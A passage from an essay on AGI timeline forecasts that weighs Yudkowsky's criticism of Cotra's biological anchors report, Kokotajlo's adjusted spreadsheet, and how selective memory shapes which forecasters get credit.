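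He made a riskier claim in the same essay, in a passage that *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes. He wrote that if deep learning was still the leading method at the end, it would be because "Vinge was right and the world ended before 2030". If deep learning produces AGI in 2035, he will have been wrong about that, even though Cotra's date will have been much too late.

One critic of Alexander's essay replied that forecasts should be judged by their accuracy, and that Yudkowsky's had been much more accurate. The critic said averaging rough guesses had failed because errors partly cancel only when every guess has some connection to the truth. In that case, multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an answer within a factor of five. The critic compared Cotra's extreme anchors to an economist's growth forecast that allowed for the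 Second Coming at one end and generous aliens at the other. A prime minister would have good reason to doubt the rest of that forecast even if the two extremes cancelled out.

Yudkowsky made a similar point with an old story about an engineer who charges $5 for making a chalk mark on a broken machine and $495 for knowing where to make it. He thought producing a 169-page report was the $5 part, which any bureaucracy could do. The comparison assumes that he knew where to put the mark. If most forecasters in late 2026 are right, he was correct that Cotra's date was too late, but he gave readers no way to work out a better one.

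Kokotajlo changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky said that the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050, and asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that his intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. If AGI arrives in about 2030, the framework will deserve some credit for helping him think, but most of the credit should go to Kokotajlo, because other users of the spreadsheet got much later dates.

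### Who gets remembered

The table has so many forecasts that if AGI arrives in any year from 2027 to 2060, it will be within four years of at least one of them. An arrival in 2030 would favour Kurzweil and Legg, while one in 2045 would favour Moravec's 2040 and Cotra's 2022 revision. People would then be tempted to conclude that whoever came closest had a sound method.

Whichever side came closer should also be compared with less well-known forecasters. In a 2014 survey, the median AI expert gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040. If it arrives around 2030, that survey will have been closer than Cotra's report, which came six years later and involved far more work.

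Admirers of a forecaster who has given several dates can also choose which to cite. Yudkowsky's supporters usually start with what he said in 2021 and ignore his 1999 forecast of AI in 2020, which he has disowned. Moravec's supporters can ignore his 1978 forecast. Karnofsky praised Moravec for a much earlier date that Moravec probably never gave. Moravec's published dates were closer to Karnofsky's own median, so on Karnofsky's view he deserved more praise than he got.
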